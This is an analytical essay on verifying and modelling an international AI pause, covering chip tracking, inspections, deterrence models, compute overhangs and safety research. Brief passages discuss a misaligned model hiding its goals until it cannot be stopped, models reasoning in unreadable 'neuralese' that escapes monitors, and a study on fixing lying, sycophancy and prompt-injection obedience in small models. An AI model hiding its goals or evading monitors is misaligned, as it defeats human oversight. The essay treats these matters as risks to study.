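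How quickly inspectors would have to find a hidden site depends on the pause's compute limit. If each H100 performs 10¹⁵ FLOP per second, 10,000 of them would pass the MIRI draft's limit of 10²⁴ FLOP in about 28 hours. Two other proposals that Koopmanschap and Barten compare set the limit at 10²⁷ FLOP, and the same site would take more than three years to reach it. The stricter limit would therefore be much harder to enforce against a site that already existed. But a model just above 10²⁴ FLOP would be far less capable than today's frontier systems, so missing one would matter less.

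### Confirming what declared data centres do

The chips in a declared data centre could be used to answer customers' questions, which most proposals would allow, or to train a forbidden model. One way to tell is to have the owner record every job the chips run. Inspectors would rerun some of these jobs to see whether they gave the recorded results, then check whether the unexplained chip-hours were enough for a forbidden training run.

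They might not need to repeat many. Suppose that 1% of the records were false and that repeating a job always exposed a false one. If inspectors chose 300 jobs at random, their chance of finding at least one false record would be

1 − 0.99³⁰⁰ ≈ 95%.

The difficulty is finding suitable computers on which to repeat the jobs. They would have to handle company secrets without leaking them, and both countries would have to trust the results. Scher and Thiergart call this "a tall order". Reporting only totals would be less intrusive, but *There is no need for mutually trusted chips* argues that figures such as the share of compute used for training would not be enough to expose secret AI development.

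Other methods would control or monitor the connections between chips. Chips must exchange far more data to train a large model than to answer questions with it, so inspectors could restrict training by limiting how much data passes between groups of chips. Scher and Thiergart think this would require physical access to the data centre but only small changes to existing technology. A secure processor attached to each AI chip could provide more detailed checks. The two researchers estimate that engineers could design and test one version in less than two years and then add it to existing chips.

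Baker, Kulp and colleagues (2025), in *Verifying International Agreements on AI*, recommend combining methods, so that a failure in one would not defeat the whole system. They describe six largely independent layers:

- security features inside AI chips
- devices that record the data passing between chips
- sensors that measure things such as power use
- whistleblower programmes
- interviews with staff
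- national intelligence work

The last three layers could provide some assurance with little preparation. Baker and colleagues expect that countries could get around the first three until engineers solve a long list of problems. Their analysis covers projects that use thousands of chips for several months, so it does not show that the layers would catch smaller projects.

Estimates of how long this would take differ. Plan A estimates that developing the technology would take one or two years. Scher and Thiergart wrote that the vast majority of the methods they studied needed years of research before they could be used. Much of the work is still at the design stage. *A system overview for near term low trust AI compute verification* proposes one system and asks readers to look for flaws before anyone tests it in a laboratory. IFP, an American think tank, has proposed prizes, test sites and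 a fully verifiable data centre to speed up development.

In the meantime, inspectors could have owners switch off any chips the inspectors could not check. Confirming that a chip is off is much easier than confirming what it is calculating. But leaving chips off would be expensive, and a country might refuse to join an agreement that shut down much of its AI industry.

Plan A limits how capable models can be, so it would also require tests of what they can do. Inspectors would have to confirm that the model they tested was the one the company used. Scher and Thiergart warn that even then, the science of testing AI may be too undeveloped to verify many important properties.

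### Detecting forbidden research

Research is much harder to observe than training. Scher notes that chips and data centres are the only parts of AI research with a noticeable physical presence, and that research needs relatively few chips. He knows of no way to find every group of eight H100s, although many useful ideas have been developed with no more than that. If AI systems took over the research, a secret project might not need human experts, who could expose it by reporting it or by disappearing from public work.

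These facts strongly suggest that a complete ban on AI research would be impossible to verify, but they are weaker evidence against a less ambitious system. Researchers keep notes, write code and talk to colleagues, and relatively few people currently have the skills to advance the frontier. A new method would also be most useful when run on many chips. If most large data centres were under inspection, using the method there could expose the research behind it.

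Scher lists 28 ways to detect or prevent forbidden research. Inspectors could interview researchers, review research plans before experiments began, or work full-time inside AI companies, as resident inspectors have done at every US nuclear power plant since 1978. AI tools could screen a company's code and report only possible violations, which would protect some of its secrets. Inspectors could also test new models and investigate any improvement that the permitted methods did not explain.

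Whistleblower programmes, interviews and ordinary intelligence work would be easy to start. AI-assisted code review could adapt tools that programmers already use, but inspectors would need to know that the AI was reliable and that the company had shown it all the relevant code. Methods for checking whether chips are running forbidden experiments need much more development. Scher gives no date by which all this might be ready.

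A ban could reduce research even if inspectors missed many violations, because most people and companies obey the law and investors would avoid illegal work. Scher guesses that total effort on frontier research would fall to 1–10% of its previous level, but calls the figure speculative. He also warns that governments could misuse the system to suppress legitimate research or monitor political opponents.

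### Could Plan A locate 98.5% of the chips?

Plan A would locate 98.5% of AI chips and place them in audited data centres, according to a summary, *AI Futures Project Releases Plan A* (2026). The plan also assumes it would take about ten years before anyone could do dangerous work with computing power that nobody could track. *Additional Research for Plan A* is less certain about secret projects than the precise percentage suggests. It calls its model of them a best guess and acknowledges that many members of the team had different intuitions.

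Koopmanschap and Barten do not assess Plan A, but their figures can be compared with it. If 1.5% of today's 20.2 million frontier AI chips were missing, that would be about 300,000 chips. Koopmanschap and Barten think roughly a million, or about 5%, might remain unaccounted for after further tracing. Inspectors with access to company records might find most of these, but the chips still missing would probably include any that a government was hiding.

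The missing share would also fall as the industry grew, as long as governments tracked every new chip. If the world's stock tripled and the number of missing chips stayed at a million, the missing share would fall below 2%. So accounting for 98.5% of chips looks achievable if tracking starts several years before the pause, and less likely if it starts on the day governments sign the agreement. But if the total reached 200 million, the missing 1.5% would still be 3 million chips.

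The ten-year assumption depends heavily on how quickly methods improve. Suppose that a secret project has 1.5% of the world's AI chips and never gets more. Count it as dangerous once better methods let it do as much as all the world's AI chips could do at the start of the pause. If the compute needed for a given capability falls by a factor of f each year, this takes

ln(1/0.015) / ln(f) years.

The answer is about 3.8 years at the historical rate that Scher and colleagues cite, f = 3. Slowing progress to f = 1.5 would extend it to about ten years. This is only an illustration, since a dangerous system might need more or less compute, and the missing chips might belong to many separate groups. But it shows that a ten-year window could depend on slowing research as well as finding chips.

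Koopmanschap and Barten similarly expect that tracking new chips and monitoring known ones will remain workable as dangerous AI becomes cheaper to train. They expect finding hidden sites to become impractical first, because inspectors would have to look for smaller buildings and many more people could afford to break the rules.

### Would auditors with full access be enough today?

The AI Frontiers commentary *An International AI Slowdown Is Ready Whenever Politicians Are* (2026) argues that governments could begin a slowdown without waiting for better technology. Under its proposal, American and Chinese inspectors would work inside each other's leading AI companies. They could question employees, enter data centres, and read internal messages, code and records of how the company used its chips. They could not run the company or change its systems.

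Companies already collect much of this information. Many record what employees type and see on their screens, and they save logs of their experiments. Inspectors could use AI to search these records for possible violations, then examine those themselves. They might check whether AI systems were conducting research without human direction, or which skills a company was trying to improve in its models through training. According to AI Frontiers, this could support many years of delay, during which engineers could develop better tools.

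Companies would have to reveal many of their secrets. AI Frontiers replies that rival governments can already steal most of them by hacking companies or recruiting employees. It also cites the inspectors who entered American and Soviet military bases to count nuclear warheads. But a government would find it easier to tolerate thefts it might prevent or limit than to give its main rival permanent access. Some AI companies also do military work, which would make full access harder to accept.

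The argument is fairly convincing for known companies. Scher and Thiergart also think physical access could often replace technology that does not yet exist. But an inspector in a known company cannot see a secret project elsewhere. To detect those projects, AI Frontiers relies on chip sales records, satellite pictures and electricity use, which have the same weakness with small sites described earlier. So auditors could probably support a slowdown of the main companies today, but they could not confirm that all forbidden work had stopped.

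### How much time would the other country have?

Even if inspectors found a secret project, the country that had kept its promise would need time to restart its own work. *Agreements Have a Clock* (Gan, 2026) models this as a contest between a leader and a follower. In its main example, the follower is where the leader was six months earlier.

If the leader stopped and the follower carried on, it might seem that the follower would draw level in six months. In the model it needs 12. The follower advances partly through its own research and partly by learning from the leader. At first, 81% of its progress comes from the leader, but as the gap narrows it has less left to learn and must rely on its own slower research. In a simplified version where the follower's own research runs at a constant speed, the catch-up time T is

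T = (1/d) × ln(1 + dG/a).

G is the gap in capability, d is the share of that gap the follower closes each month by learning from the leader, and a is the speed of the follower's own research. If the follower initially gains about four times as much from learning from the leader as from its own research, T is about twice the six-month lead.

Suppose now that both countries pause their AI research but continue to build data centres. Neither improves its AI, so the gap between them stays the same. Gan assumes that compute doubles every six months but brings diminishing returns, so the potential speed of research doubles only once a year. A follower that started cheating after a year would have much more compute than one that started on the first day, and would catch the leader in 8.61 months. If it started after two years, it would need only 5.74 months.

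The leader could therefore lose more than half its time to respond without any visible change in its lead. A rule that gave inspectors ten months to detect cheating would be fast enough at the start of the pause but too slow after a year.

### Making cheating unattractive at an acceptable cost

Gan then asks when two countries would keep such an agreement. Each country's payoff combines its chance of avoiding catastrophe, its control over advanced AI and its costs. Mutual cooperation is worth C = 2.5 to each country, and an open race is worth R = 1. A successful secret breakout is worth B = 3.2 to the country that cheats. A country that keeps waiting while its rival advances gets only 0.6.

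A government will comply if cheating is too risky. Let w be the number of months the other country has to respond, and m the rate at which monitoring would expose a cheat, in findings per month. The chance of a finding in time is 1 − e^(−mw). If there is one, the other country restarts and the cheat gets only the payoff from a race. If not, the cheat gets the larger payoff from a breakout. Compliance is at least as good as this gamble when

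m ≥ ln[(B − R)/(C − R)] / w = 0.383 / w.

This is the deterrence condition. Less time to respond means that monitoring must be better.

Both governments must also be willing to pay. In the main example, monitoring costs each of them 27m, so a higher rate of findings costs more. A government will join only if cooperation is still worth at least as much as a race after it has paid:

C − 27m ≥ R, so m ≤ 1.5 / 27 ≈ 0.0556.

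This is the participation condition. Both conditions can hold only if w is at least 0.383 / 0.0556, or about 6.89 months. With less time than that, the burden of the monitoring needed to deter cheating would outweigh what either country gained from the agreement.

| Months into the pause | Months the follower needs to catch up | Findings per month needed to deter it | Can cooperation hold? |
|---|---|---|---|
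| 0 | 12.00 | 0.0319 | Yes |
| 6 | 10.25 | 0.0374 | Yes |
| 12 | 8.61 | 0.0445 | Yes |
| 18 | 7.10 | 0.0539 | Yes |
| 24 | 5.74 | 0.0667 | No |

Cooperation fails once the catch-up time reaches 6.89 months, in month 18.9 of the pause. Even before then, most attempts to cheat could succeed. At the start, monitoring that is just good enough for deterrence has a 32% chance of exposing a breakout in time. If both governments spent as much as they were willing to, the chance would rise to about 49%.

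The agreement can still hold, because governments that expect a one-in-three chance of exposure prefer to comply. Those odds might satisfy a government worried about losing some influence, but not one that thought a single breakout could kill everyone. To catch 90% of cheats within 12 months, monitoring would have to produce about 0.19 findings per month, roughly three and a half times the most either country would pay for.

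### What would change the date?

Small changes to Gan's main example shift the failure date a great deal. The example has a planned pause of 36 months and assumes that a country can restart its work immediately.

| Change to the main example | Last month in which cooperation can hold |
|---|---|
| No change | 18.9 |
| Monitoring costs half as much | 31.8, when the model stops applying |
| Monitoring costs twice as much | Never |
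| Restarting takes two months | 10.9 |
| Compute doubles every three months | 10.9 |
| The follower has as much compute as the leader | Never |
| The follower matches the leader's safety research | 25.5 |

With cheaper monitoring, cooperation does not fail in month 31.8, because the leader would restart on schedule in month 36, before a new secret project could overtake it. Cheaper monitoring would also help countries with similar amounts of compute. A follower that matched the leader's compute but was six months behind would need 4.4 months to catch up. No agreement could start at the original monitoring cost, but one could at half that cost, because countries would need only 3.45 months to respond.

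Limiting new chips, as the MIRI draft would allow, should also help. In this model, the catch-up time falls because computing power keeps growing, so it would fall more slowly if countries built fewer data centres during the pause. Plan A proposes a pause of about five years, with computing power expected to grow, so it would depend more on cheap monitoring or some other way of extending the time to respond.

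The model may also exaggerate what a breakout achieves, because it treats overtaking the paused leader as a victory. In Gan's simulation, even if the follower starts cheating on the first day and the leader waits all 36 months, the leader still reaches the most advanced level of AI first after it restarts. The follower's temporary lead would matter only if the follower could use it before then, perhaps to gain a military advantage.

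### The modelled risk of catastrophe

Gan also estimates the chance of a catastrophe while AI develops from automating machine-learning engineering to outperforming human scientists in every field. If both countries race, the chance is 80%. A mutual pause of 12 months reduces it to 27%, because both continue safety research while they wait. If only the leader pauses for 12 months, the chance is 29%. In the model, a mutual pause is better mainly because it can last longer. The leader cannot pause alone for more than 12 months without losing its lead. A mutual pause of 24 months reduces the chance of a catastrophe to 7%.

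These figures assume that the first country to finish ends the danger from both, perhaps by using its AI to stop the other's project, which Gan calls first-arrival closure. If the follower instead continues until it also finishes, the risk after a 24-month mutual pause is 79% instead of 7%, and the risk from racing is 99%. Most of the danger remains despite the pause because the follower knows less about safety and keeps building more capable AI. The lower figures are therefore unreliable if the first country couldn't safely stop the second.

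Nobody has measured most of the model's inputs. The six-month lag, the 12-month catch-up time and the 75% risk from the leader's own full-speed development are based on judgements by the AI Futures Project. Gan chose the cost of monitoring and the value of controlling advanced AI for the example, and says there is no evidence to guide the choice of value. The model also assumes that every finding is correct and public. A false alarm, or evidence that a government could not reveal without exposing a spy, could make the decision to restart much harder.

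The calculation of the 18.9-month date also assumes a 40% chance of catastrophe in a race, compared with 80% in the simulation. At 80%, a leader that caught the follower cheating at the start would prefer to keep waiting, since restarting the race would probably end in catastrophe. The follower would know this, so the threat to restart would not deter it. In this version, cooperation can hold only from month 6.1, when safety research has made a race less dangerous, until month 10.4.

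## How much would a pause slow AI progress?

A two-year pause could delay transformative AI by anywhere from almost nothing to nearly three years, depending on what work continued during the pause. If researchers kept improving their methods and factories kept making chips, developers could catch up soon after the pause ended. If that work stopped too, developers would restart where they had left off, perhaps with fewer chip factories than if there had been no pause. Most proposals fall between these two cases, and their effect depends largely on how well researchers can improve AI without bigger computers.

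### How fast are compute and algorithms improving?

The largest training runs use several times more compute each year. *Toward a Global Regime for Compute Governance* (Al Ramiah, Koopmanschap and colleagues, 2025) cites an Epoch AI figure that the compute used to train top models grew 1.5 billion-fold in fourteen years, which works out to about 4.5x a year. *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI* (Gundlach, Fogelson and colleagues, 2025) uses a similar rate of 4.1x a year for notable models.

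Researchers measure algorithmic progress indirectly, by estimating how much less compute new methods need to match an old result. In *Measuring the Algorithmic Efficiency of Neural Networks* (2020), Hernandez and Brown found that matching AlexNet at image recognition took 44 times less compute in 2019 than in 2012, a gain of about 1.7x a year. For language models, Ho and colleagues estimated a gain of 2.83x a year between 2012 and 2023, while Gundlach and colleagues estimated 2.1x for the same period. In *Forecasting AI Time Horizon Under Compute Slowdowns* (2025), Whitfill, Snodin and Becker measured progress by the length of the tasks that AI can complete, and estimated about 3.5x a year. Their 95% confidence interval runs from about 2x to 37x, so the true rate could be far from any of these estimates.

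### A worked example

Suppose that transformative AI needs 1,000 times today's effective compute, which is physical compute multiplied by the efficiency gained from better algorithms. The 1,000 is invented. If training compute grows 5x a year and algorithms improve 3x a year, effective compute grows 15x a year, and reaching the target takes

ln(1,000) / ln(5 × 3) ≈ 2.55 years.

If governments froze training compute until then, the whole gain would have to come from algorithms.

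| Growth in training compute | Improvement in algorithms | Years to reach 1,000 times |
|---|---|---|
| 5x a year | 3x a year | about 2.5 |
| None | 3x a year | about 6.3 |
| None | 2.1x a year | about 9.3 |
| None | 1.5x a year | about 17 |

With Whitfill and colleagues' interval of 2x to 37x, the wait under a freeze could be anywhere from about two years to ten.

A freeze that ended after two years would cause a much shorter delay. If algorithms kept improving at 3x a year, they would be nine times as efficient by the end of the freeze, leaving a factor of 111 to gain. At the normal 15x a year, that would take another 1.7 years. Transformative AI would arrive after about 3.7 years instead of 2.5, a delay of 1.2 years. If the rules also slowed algorithms to 1.5x a year during the freeze, the delay would be 1.7 years.

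Effective compute is a convenient simplification that may exaggerate how much progress a freeze would allow. *GATE* (2025), an economic model of AI automation, also uses it, but warns that algorithms may improve faster at making old capabilities cheaper than at producing new ones. A developer who can train last year's model for a third of its original cost can't necessarily train next year's model for that original cost. The estimates above all start from results that someone had already achieved.

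### Would algorithms keep improving on the same computers?

Gundlach and colleagues give a more specific reason to doubt that algorithms would keep improving at 3x a year. They trained small language models with older and newer methods, then compared how much compute each needed to predict text equally well. When they changed one component at a time, most changes saved less than half the compute. Several changes together reduced the compute needed by a factor of 7.9, whereas multiplying their separate effects gives a factor of 21.7.

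They then compared the transformer with the LSTM, an older design for language models. The transformer was about 8 times as efficient at a low level of performance and 29 times as efficient at a higher one, so its advantage grew as the models improved. Extrapolating this trend to a training run of about 1.3 × 10²² FLOP, typical of 2023, implied that even an early transformer was 352 times as efficient as an LSTM. Developers had also learned to balance model size against the amount of training data, which matters most in large runs. Measured in logarithms, these two advances account for 88% of the total gain that Gundlach and colleagues reconstruct, close to the 90% guessed by the commenter who defended Plan A.

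For someone limited to runs of 10¹⁶ FLOP, a decade of new methods might have improved efficiency by only 20x, or about 1.35x a year. At that rate, if hardware were frozen, reaching 1,000 times today's effective compute would take 23 years.

Part of what looks like algorithmic progress may therefore come from bigger computers. If a method's advantage grows with scale, its measured efficiency rises every year that training runs get larger, even if nobody invents anything. In an example from Gundlach and colleagues, a series of ever larger transformers seems to gain 63% a year in efficiency when compared with LSTMs, but nothing after the first model when compared with a simpler transformer. A freeze would end this kind of progress immediately. It could also hide new discoveries, because a method that would greatly improve a huge model may show little benefit in a small one.

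How much a freeze slows progress also depends on where it sets the compute limit. The MIRI draft's upper limit of 10²⁴ FLOP is about 77 times the compute used in the 2023 run in Gundlach and colleagues' calculation. Researchers permitted to train close to that limit could still find many methods that only work well at scale, but they would miss those whose benefits appear only in today's largest runs.

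These experiments are weaker evidence about the future than about the past. The largest model had only 29 million parameters, so the figures for 2023 are long extrapolations. They would change considerably if LSTMs improved with scale slightly faster or slower than they did in these small models. Gundlach and colleagues also ran no experiments on training data. In September 2026 Patel and Han published the essay *Pretraining progress is mostly coming from data*. If its title is right, tests of model designs leave out the main source of recent gains, and nobody knows how much those gains depend on scale.

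The study also stops in 2023, when developers had not yet trained models to reason at length before answering. Ho and Berg estimate that this change improved models as much as a tenfold increase in training compute would have, although such models cost more to run. A pause that limited training but not use would still let developers have existing models reason for longer.

#### Experiments also need chips

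Whitfill and colleagues reach a similar conclusion by a different route. They assume that researchers find better algorithms by running experiments, and that ideas get harder to find as the easy ones run out. Under these assumptions, algorithms improve at a steady rate only if the compute for experiments keeps growing:

growth rate of algorithms = (λ/β) × growth rate of experimental compute.

Here λ measures how much extra experiments help, and β measures how quickly ideas get harder to find. If experimental compute stopped growing, researchers would still make discoveries, but each year's percentage gain would be smaller than the last.

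A second version of the model counts researchers as well as chips. It uses estimates for OpenAI in which λ/β is about 0.95, people contribute about 67% of the research input, and the number of staff grows 1.6x a year. If compute stayed flat and staff kept growing at that rate, these figures would imply a long-run growth rate of

0.95 × 0.67 × ln(1.6) ≈ 0.30,

or about 1.35x a year. The match with the figure for small training runs is a coincidence, since one concerns the size of a run and the other the supply of experiments. But both suggest that 3x a year is too fast for a long freeze. The slowdown would take several years to appear in full, so 3x may be a better guide to a short pause.

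This reasoning applies only if the pause limits experiments. Whitfill and colleagues assume in one calculation that training uses about a tenth of a company's research compute. A ban on large training runs could let companies use the other nine-tenths for smaller experiments, along with any chips they no longer needed for training. They might not find methods that work only at scale, but they would have plenty of computing power to look for others.

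### What would build up during a pause?

After a pause, developers could resume at a faster pace because of a compute overhang. This is the room for rapid progress that builds up when chips or methods improve while training is held back. Chips used to answer customers' questions during the pause can be part of the overhang, because their owners could switch them to training when it ends.

In the worked example, two years of normal chip growth would let developers start a training run with 25 times as much compute as before. Algorithms would also be nine times as efficient, so effective compute would rise by a factor of 225, as much as it would have without the pause. The progress would come in one step, as soon as somebody finished a training run. The next table shows how the delay from a two-year pause depends on what continues during it.

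| During the pause | After the pause | Delay |
|---|---|---|
| Algorithms improve 3x a year and chips grow 5x a year | Normal growth from a higher starting point | None |
| Algorithms improve 1.5x a year and chips grow 5x a year | Normal growth from a higher starting point | 0.5 years |
| Algorithms improve 3x a year, with no new chips | Normal growth | 1.2 years |
| Algorithms improve 1.5x a year, with no new chips | Normal growth | 1.7 years |
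| No progress at all | Normal growth | 2 years |
| No progress at all | Compute grows only 2.5x a year | 2.9 years |

The first row probably underestimates how much a pause could slow progress. One reason is that a large training run takes months. Another is that the supply of chips may grow more slowly than the largest training runs have, because part of that growth came from developers spending more on each run. If usable chips grew only 2.5x a year during the pause, the delay would be about half a year even if algorithms kept improving at full speed.

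The outcome in the last row is possible because chip factories take years to build. If manufacturers cancelled new factories during the pause, developers might face a chip shortage for years after it ended. Without new production, a long pause would also shrink the overhang as old chips failed.

Stopping chip production would have a different effect from stopping chip research. *Slowing Moore's Law* argues that if research ended, factories could find some further savings in existing designs but would soon run out of improvements. They could still make more of the same chips, so an overhang would keep growing. If the factories closed and research continued, chip designs would keep improving, but there would be no affordable way to make them. When the pause ended, developers would restart with little extra computing power, though the first new factories could make much better chips.

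A pause that protected AI companies' income would tend to increase the overhang. AI Futures Project's *How to pace the US frontier*, a set of proposals for American regulation, suggests that governments could impose a temporary pause by making companies use all their compute to serve outside customers. Companies would have no chips for training, but they could spend their revenue on more chips. They could also generate and save training data before the rule took effect, and their engineers could keep making existing models cheaper to run. Demand might stay high for a long time. According to *AI 2027's author returns with a plan to change the ending*, a summary of the case for Plan A, even AI frozen at today's capabilities would change society over the next 20 years as much as the internet did.

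Plan A lets compute grow but tries to hold back algorithmic progress. One commenter pointed out that this makes any algorithmic breakthrough more dangerous, since whoever found one could run it on far more chips than exist today. Restricting chips while letting algorithms improve would create the opposite problem, because efficient methods would accumulate before there was enough hardware to take full advantage of them. Methods are harder to control than data centres, but a country that broke the agreement would need years to build the missing chips, so the others would have longer to respond.

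An overhang matters less if governments relax the limits gradually. If the largest permitted training run grew 5x a year after a two-year pause, training runs would never make the 25-fold jump, however many chips companies had saved. But governments would have to keep enforcing the limit when companies had the most to gain from breaking it, and adjust it as algorithms improved. Al Ramiah and colleagues suggest having an expert panel use a broad set of tests, and lowering the limit whenever a model matches earlier performance with less compute. They would add a large safety margin because such tests are still imprecise.

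### How long a delay do researchers expect?

The most detailed published estimate concerns a financial slowdown rather than a ban. Whitfill and colleagues use a measure called the time horizon, developed by METR, an American nonprofit that tests AI systems. An AI model's time horizon is the length of task it completes half the time, measured by how long the task takes a skilled person. From 2019 to 2025, the time horizon doubled about every seven months, while OpenAI's research compute also grew at a steady rate. In the simplest version of their model, the two growth rates are proportional, so halving the growth rate of compute halves that of the time horizon. When research staff are also counted, the time horizon's growth rate falls by about 45% instead.

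Whitfill and colleagues checked part of their theory by comparing models of different sizes within two families, Meta's Llama 3.1 and Alibaba's Qwen 2.5. The models in each family use nearly the same methods, so the differences between them come mostly from compute. Time horizons rose with compute at a fairly constant rate across four orders of magnitude, levelling off somewhat at the highest amounts. They call the evidence consistent with their theory but not decisive.

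They then used OpenAI's spending projections, in which compute growth slows from about 2028. AI that completes month-long tasks half the time then arrives in 2033 instead of 2029, and AI that completes them 80% of the time is delayed by seven years. Harder milestones are delayed more because more of the progress towards them happens after compute growth has slowed. The delays are also longer if extra compute brings diminishing returns, in which case AI that can do week-long tasks is delayed by seven years instead of two.

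Compute keeps growing throughout this forecast, so a real freeze should have a larger effect. Whitfill and colleagues do not model a freeze, but their figures for OpenAI imply that if compute stopped growing while staff kept growing, the time horizon would eventually double only about every five years. This estimate extrapolates far beyond their data, which include no period without compute growth.

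More recent measurements also suggest that the model's dates are probably too late. In *Time Horizon 1.1* (January 2026), METR estimated that AI time horizons had doubled every 89 days since 2024. If compute growth did not speed up nearly as much, something else must have contributed to the faster progress, and limiting compute would slow progress less than the model predicts.

The longest estimate comes from a commenter in the online discussion of Plan A, who thought that restricting the chip supply could gain 15 to 30 years. He expected algorithms to keep improving, but much more slowly for lack of compute. He didn't publish a calculation. In the worked example, a delay that long would require algorithms to improve by only 1.24x to 1.48x a year with compute frozen. The more pessimistic readings of Gundlach and of Whitfill suggest roughly that rate, so the estimate is plausible if those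 readings are right and people do most of the research.

### What if AI did the research?

All these estimates could be far too long if AI systems took over AI research. Whitfill and colleagues' main model rules out a software-only singularity, in which AI improves its own software at an accelerating rate without more chips. Forethought's *Will AI R&D Automation Cause a Software Intelligence Explosion* argues that this could happen. Better AI would do more research, which would produce still better AI. Progress would accelerate if each improvement more than made up for the growing difficulty of finding the next one. The first systems able to do all the work of AI development might then lead to far more advanced ones within months, even with a fixed amount of compute.

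Forethought considers two obstacles. A fixed supply of chips limits how many experiments can run at once, and training each new generation of AI could take months. It thinks developers could plausibly overcome both, partly because better algorithms also reduce the compute needed for experiments and training runs. But if Gundlach and colleagues are right, running more small experiments would not replace the few large ones that reveal which methods work at scale.

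The staff version of Whitfill and colleagues' model can be used to estimate how much automating research could speed up progress, though they did not design it for this purpose. If AI multiplied research labour by ten every year while compute stayed flat, algorithms would eventually improve by about 4.3x a year, and the 1,000-fold gain would take less than five years instead of 23. This version assumes that extra researchers can partly make up for missing compute. If they mostly had to wait for experiments to finish, the speedup would be much smaller.

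How much a pause slows progress therefore depends heavily on when it starts. An important milestone in AI Futures Project's *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update* (2026) is the Automated Coder, an AI so useful that the leading company would sooner fire its human software engineers than stop using AI to write code. In an example from the group's proposals for American regulation, unrestricted development takes another 1.5 years to get from the Automated Coder to AI that beats top experts at virtually every mental task. A freeze on new chips that began after the Automated Coder arrived might not delay that more capable AI for long unless it also limited what AI could do inside the companies.

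The AI Futures Project suggests slowing AI progress without stopping development completely by requiring companies to use at least 70% of their compute for outside customers and 25% for published safety research. That would leave 5% for making AI more capable, and the project's modelling assumes that the safety research would improve capabilities as much as another 5% of compute. Most of the delay from such a rule would come while AI was still relatively weak.

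The other option is to let companies use only older models for AI research, perhaps those that finished training at least nine months earlier. Compared with the limits on compute, this would allow faster progress at first and slower progress once AI became very capable. It would also have little effect if AI turned out to be poor at research, which might make sceptics more willing to accept it.

Neither rule would be enough alone during a long pause. After nine months, a company's best model from the start of the pause would be old enough to be allowed to do research. The project also mentions a limit based on a model's capability, which would not expire this way. Auditors would still have to decide whether what a model was doing counted as AI research.

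## Would a pause make the AI that follows safer?

A pause would probably make later AI safer if researchers could spend it studying capable models and if the limits then rose gradually. It could make AI more dangerous if safety research stalled too, or if the agreement collapsed after years of building data centres. Much of the debate is therefore about when to pause and which kinds of progress should continue in the meantime.

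### What extra time could buy

Without a pause, companies replace their best models within months, so alignment researchers, who try to prevent misaligned AI, have little time to study each one before the next arrives. A pause would let them do more safety work for each step in capability.

Daniel Kokotajlo, who leads the AI Futures Project, told Rodriguez and Cox (2026) why he thinks a few extra months would not be enough. Developers might have to stop several times on the way to superintelligence and repeat some training runs with a different design. Safer methods might also need more computing power, which would make each run longer. A very capable system with the wrong goals might hide them until nobody could stop it, so its makers could not rely on fixing problems as they appeared. He thinks human researchers without help from AI would probably need more than a decade.

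Nobody has measured how much an extra month of research improves safety. In the main example in Gan's *Risk Ceilings and Development Deadlines* (2026), which is based on the AI Futures Project's judgements, whether a company can meet both its risk limit and its deadline depends on that number. Safety research has to cut the monthly risk from the most advanced model to about 1/57 of what it would otherwise be, which means halving it nearly six times. If the company put all its computing power into safety research, each halving would take 2.9 months, for a total of about 17. The company has 30 months to finish development, so it could meet both limits. If the research were only half as productive, the halvings would take 34 months and no plan could meet both.

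Lawmakers need time too. The European Commission proposed the AI Act in April 2021, and it came into force in August 2024. ChatGPT appeared in between, and lawmakers had to add rules for general-purpose models, which the first draft had hardly covered. According to Axios, Plan A lists governments' lack of time among the problems that a slower pace would reduce. But a government that ignored AI before a pause might also ignore it during one, especially if the pause made the danger seem less urgent.

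Less competition could also make companies more careful. Many current models work through a problem in words before they answer, and people can check those words for signs of bad intentions. A model might perform better if it reasoned in strings of numbers that nobody can read, which researchers call neuralese. A company losing a race would be tempted to build such a model. Astral Codex Ten predicts that under Plan A companies would have no reason to hurry towards unreadable reasoning, so monitors could keep checking how models reason.

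### Do researchers need better models to study?

In March 2023 the Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit, published an open letter that asked AI companies to stop training systems more powerful than GPT-4 for at least six months. The leading companies did not pause. That September the AI researcher Nora Belrose argued in an essay that a pause would probably backfire. She wrote that safety researchers learn by trying ideas on real systems, and that before GPT-3 in 2020 they had little to study and mostly produced theory. She also expected capabilities to jump when a pause ended, and research to move to countries with weaker rules.

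The first of these arguments is weaker now, because a pause would leave researchers with models that can carry out research projects, rather than with GPT-4 as in 2023. Her point about other countries applies mainly to a pause by one country or a few companies. An agreement that covered the United States, China and the chip supply chain would leave far fewer places for research to move, though some could still continue in secret projects. The jump in capabilities when a pause ends is still a serious problem because of the compute overhang.

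Better models might also do the safety research themselves. In *Automated Researchers Can Mitigate Well-characterized Alignment Failures* (August 2026), Chen, Wen and Kirchner reported a test at Anthropic in which they asked the company's model Claude Opus 4.8 to correct ten known faults in much smaller models. The faults included lying under pressure, agreeing with a user's mistaken beliefs and obeying instructions hidden in a document.

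Five copies of Claude worked on each fault for up to 48 hours. Each copy read earlier research, proposed a training method, wrote the code and trained a small model for about 30 minutes on one chip. It then sent the model to a separate program for testing and shared the result with the other copies. The rules banned training on the test questions or on answers from a stronger model. For each test, the score was the share of the possible improvement that the method achieved:

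(new score − old score) / (perfect score − old score).

Each fault had three to five of these tests, and Chen and colleagues combined the scores using a geometric mean, so a method that brought no improvement on one test scored zero overall, however well it did on the others. They rejected methods that clearly damaged a model's mathematics, general knowledge or ability to follow instructions. They also kept one test for each fault hidden from Claude.

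For all ten faults, the top method beat the untrained model on the hidden test. The gains also held when the researchers applied selected methods to models up to 4.7 times larger. But the faults did not disappear, and in two comparisons that used agreeing with users as the example fault, Claude's full set-up achieved only 23% and 29% of the possible improvement.

The study also compared Claude with 28 people who had worked on AI safety for an average of 2.5 years. Each person had up to eight hours to propose a method, and together they covered seven of the faults. Claude's best method beat the best human idea on all seven, after an average of 6.4 hours. The comparison favours Claude, because the people could not revise their ideas after seeing results and Claude's figure was the best of roughly 150 scored attempts. Chen and colleagues therefore treat the result as evidence that AI can supply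 many promising methods for people to refine.

Another of their experiments is more relevant to a pause. Claude Sonnet 5 created training data for an unfinished version of Opus 4.8, a slightly more capable model. After about 60 hours, the best result was 65% on an automated audit of the model's behaviour, compared with 72% for the version Anthropic released. This is early evidence that an AI can help align a somewhat more capable one, so safety researchers might be able to prepare for the next generation before anyone builds it.

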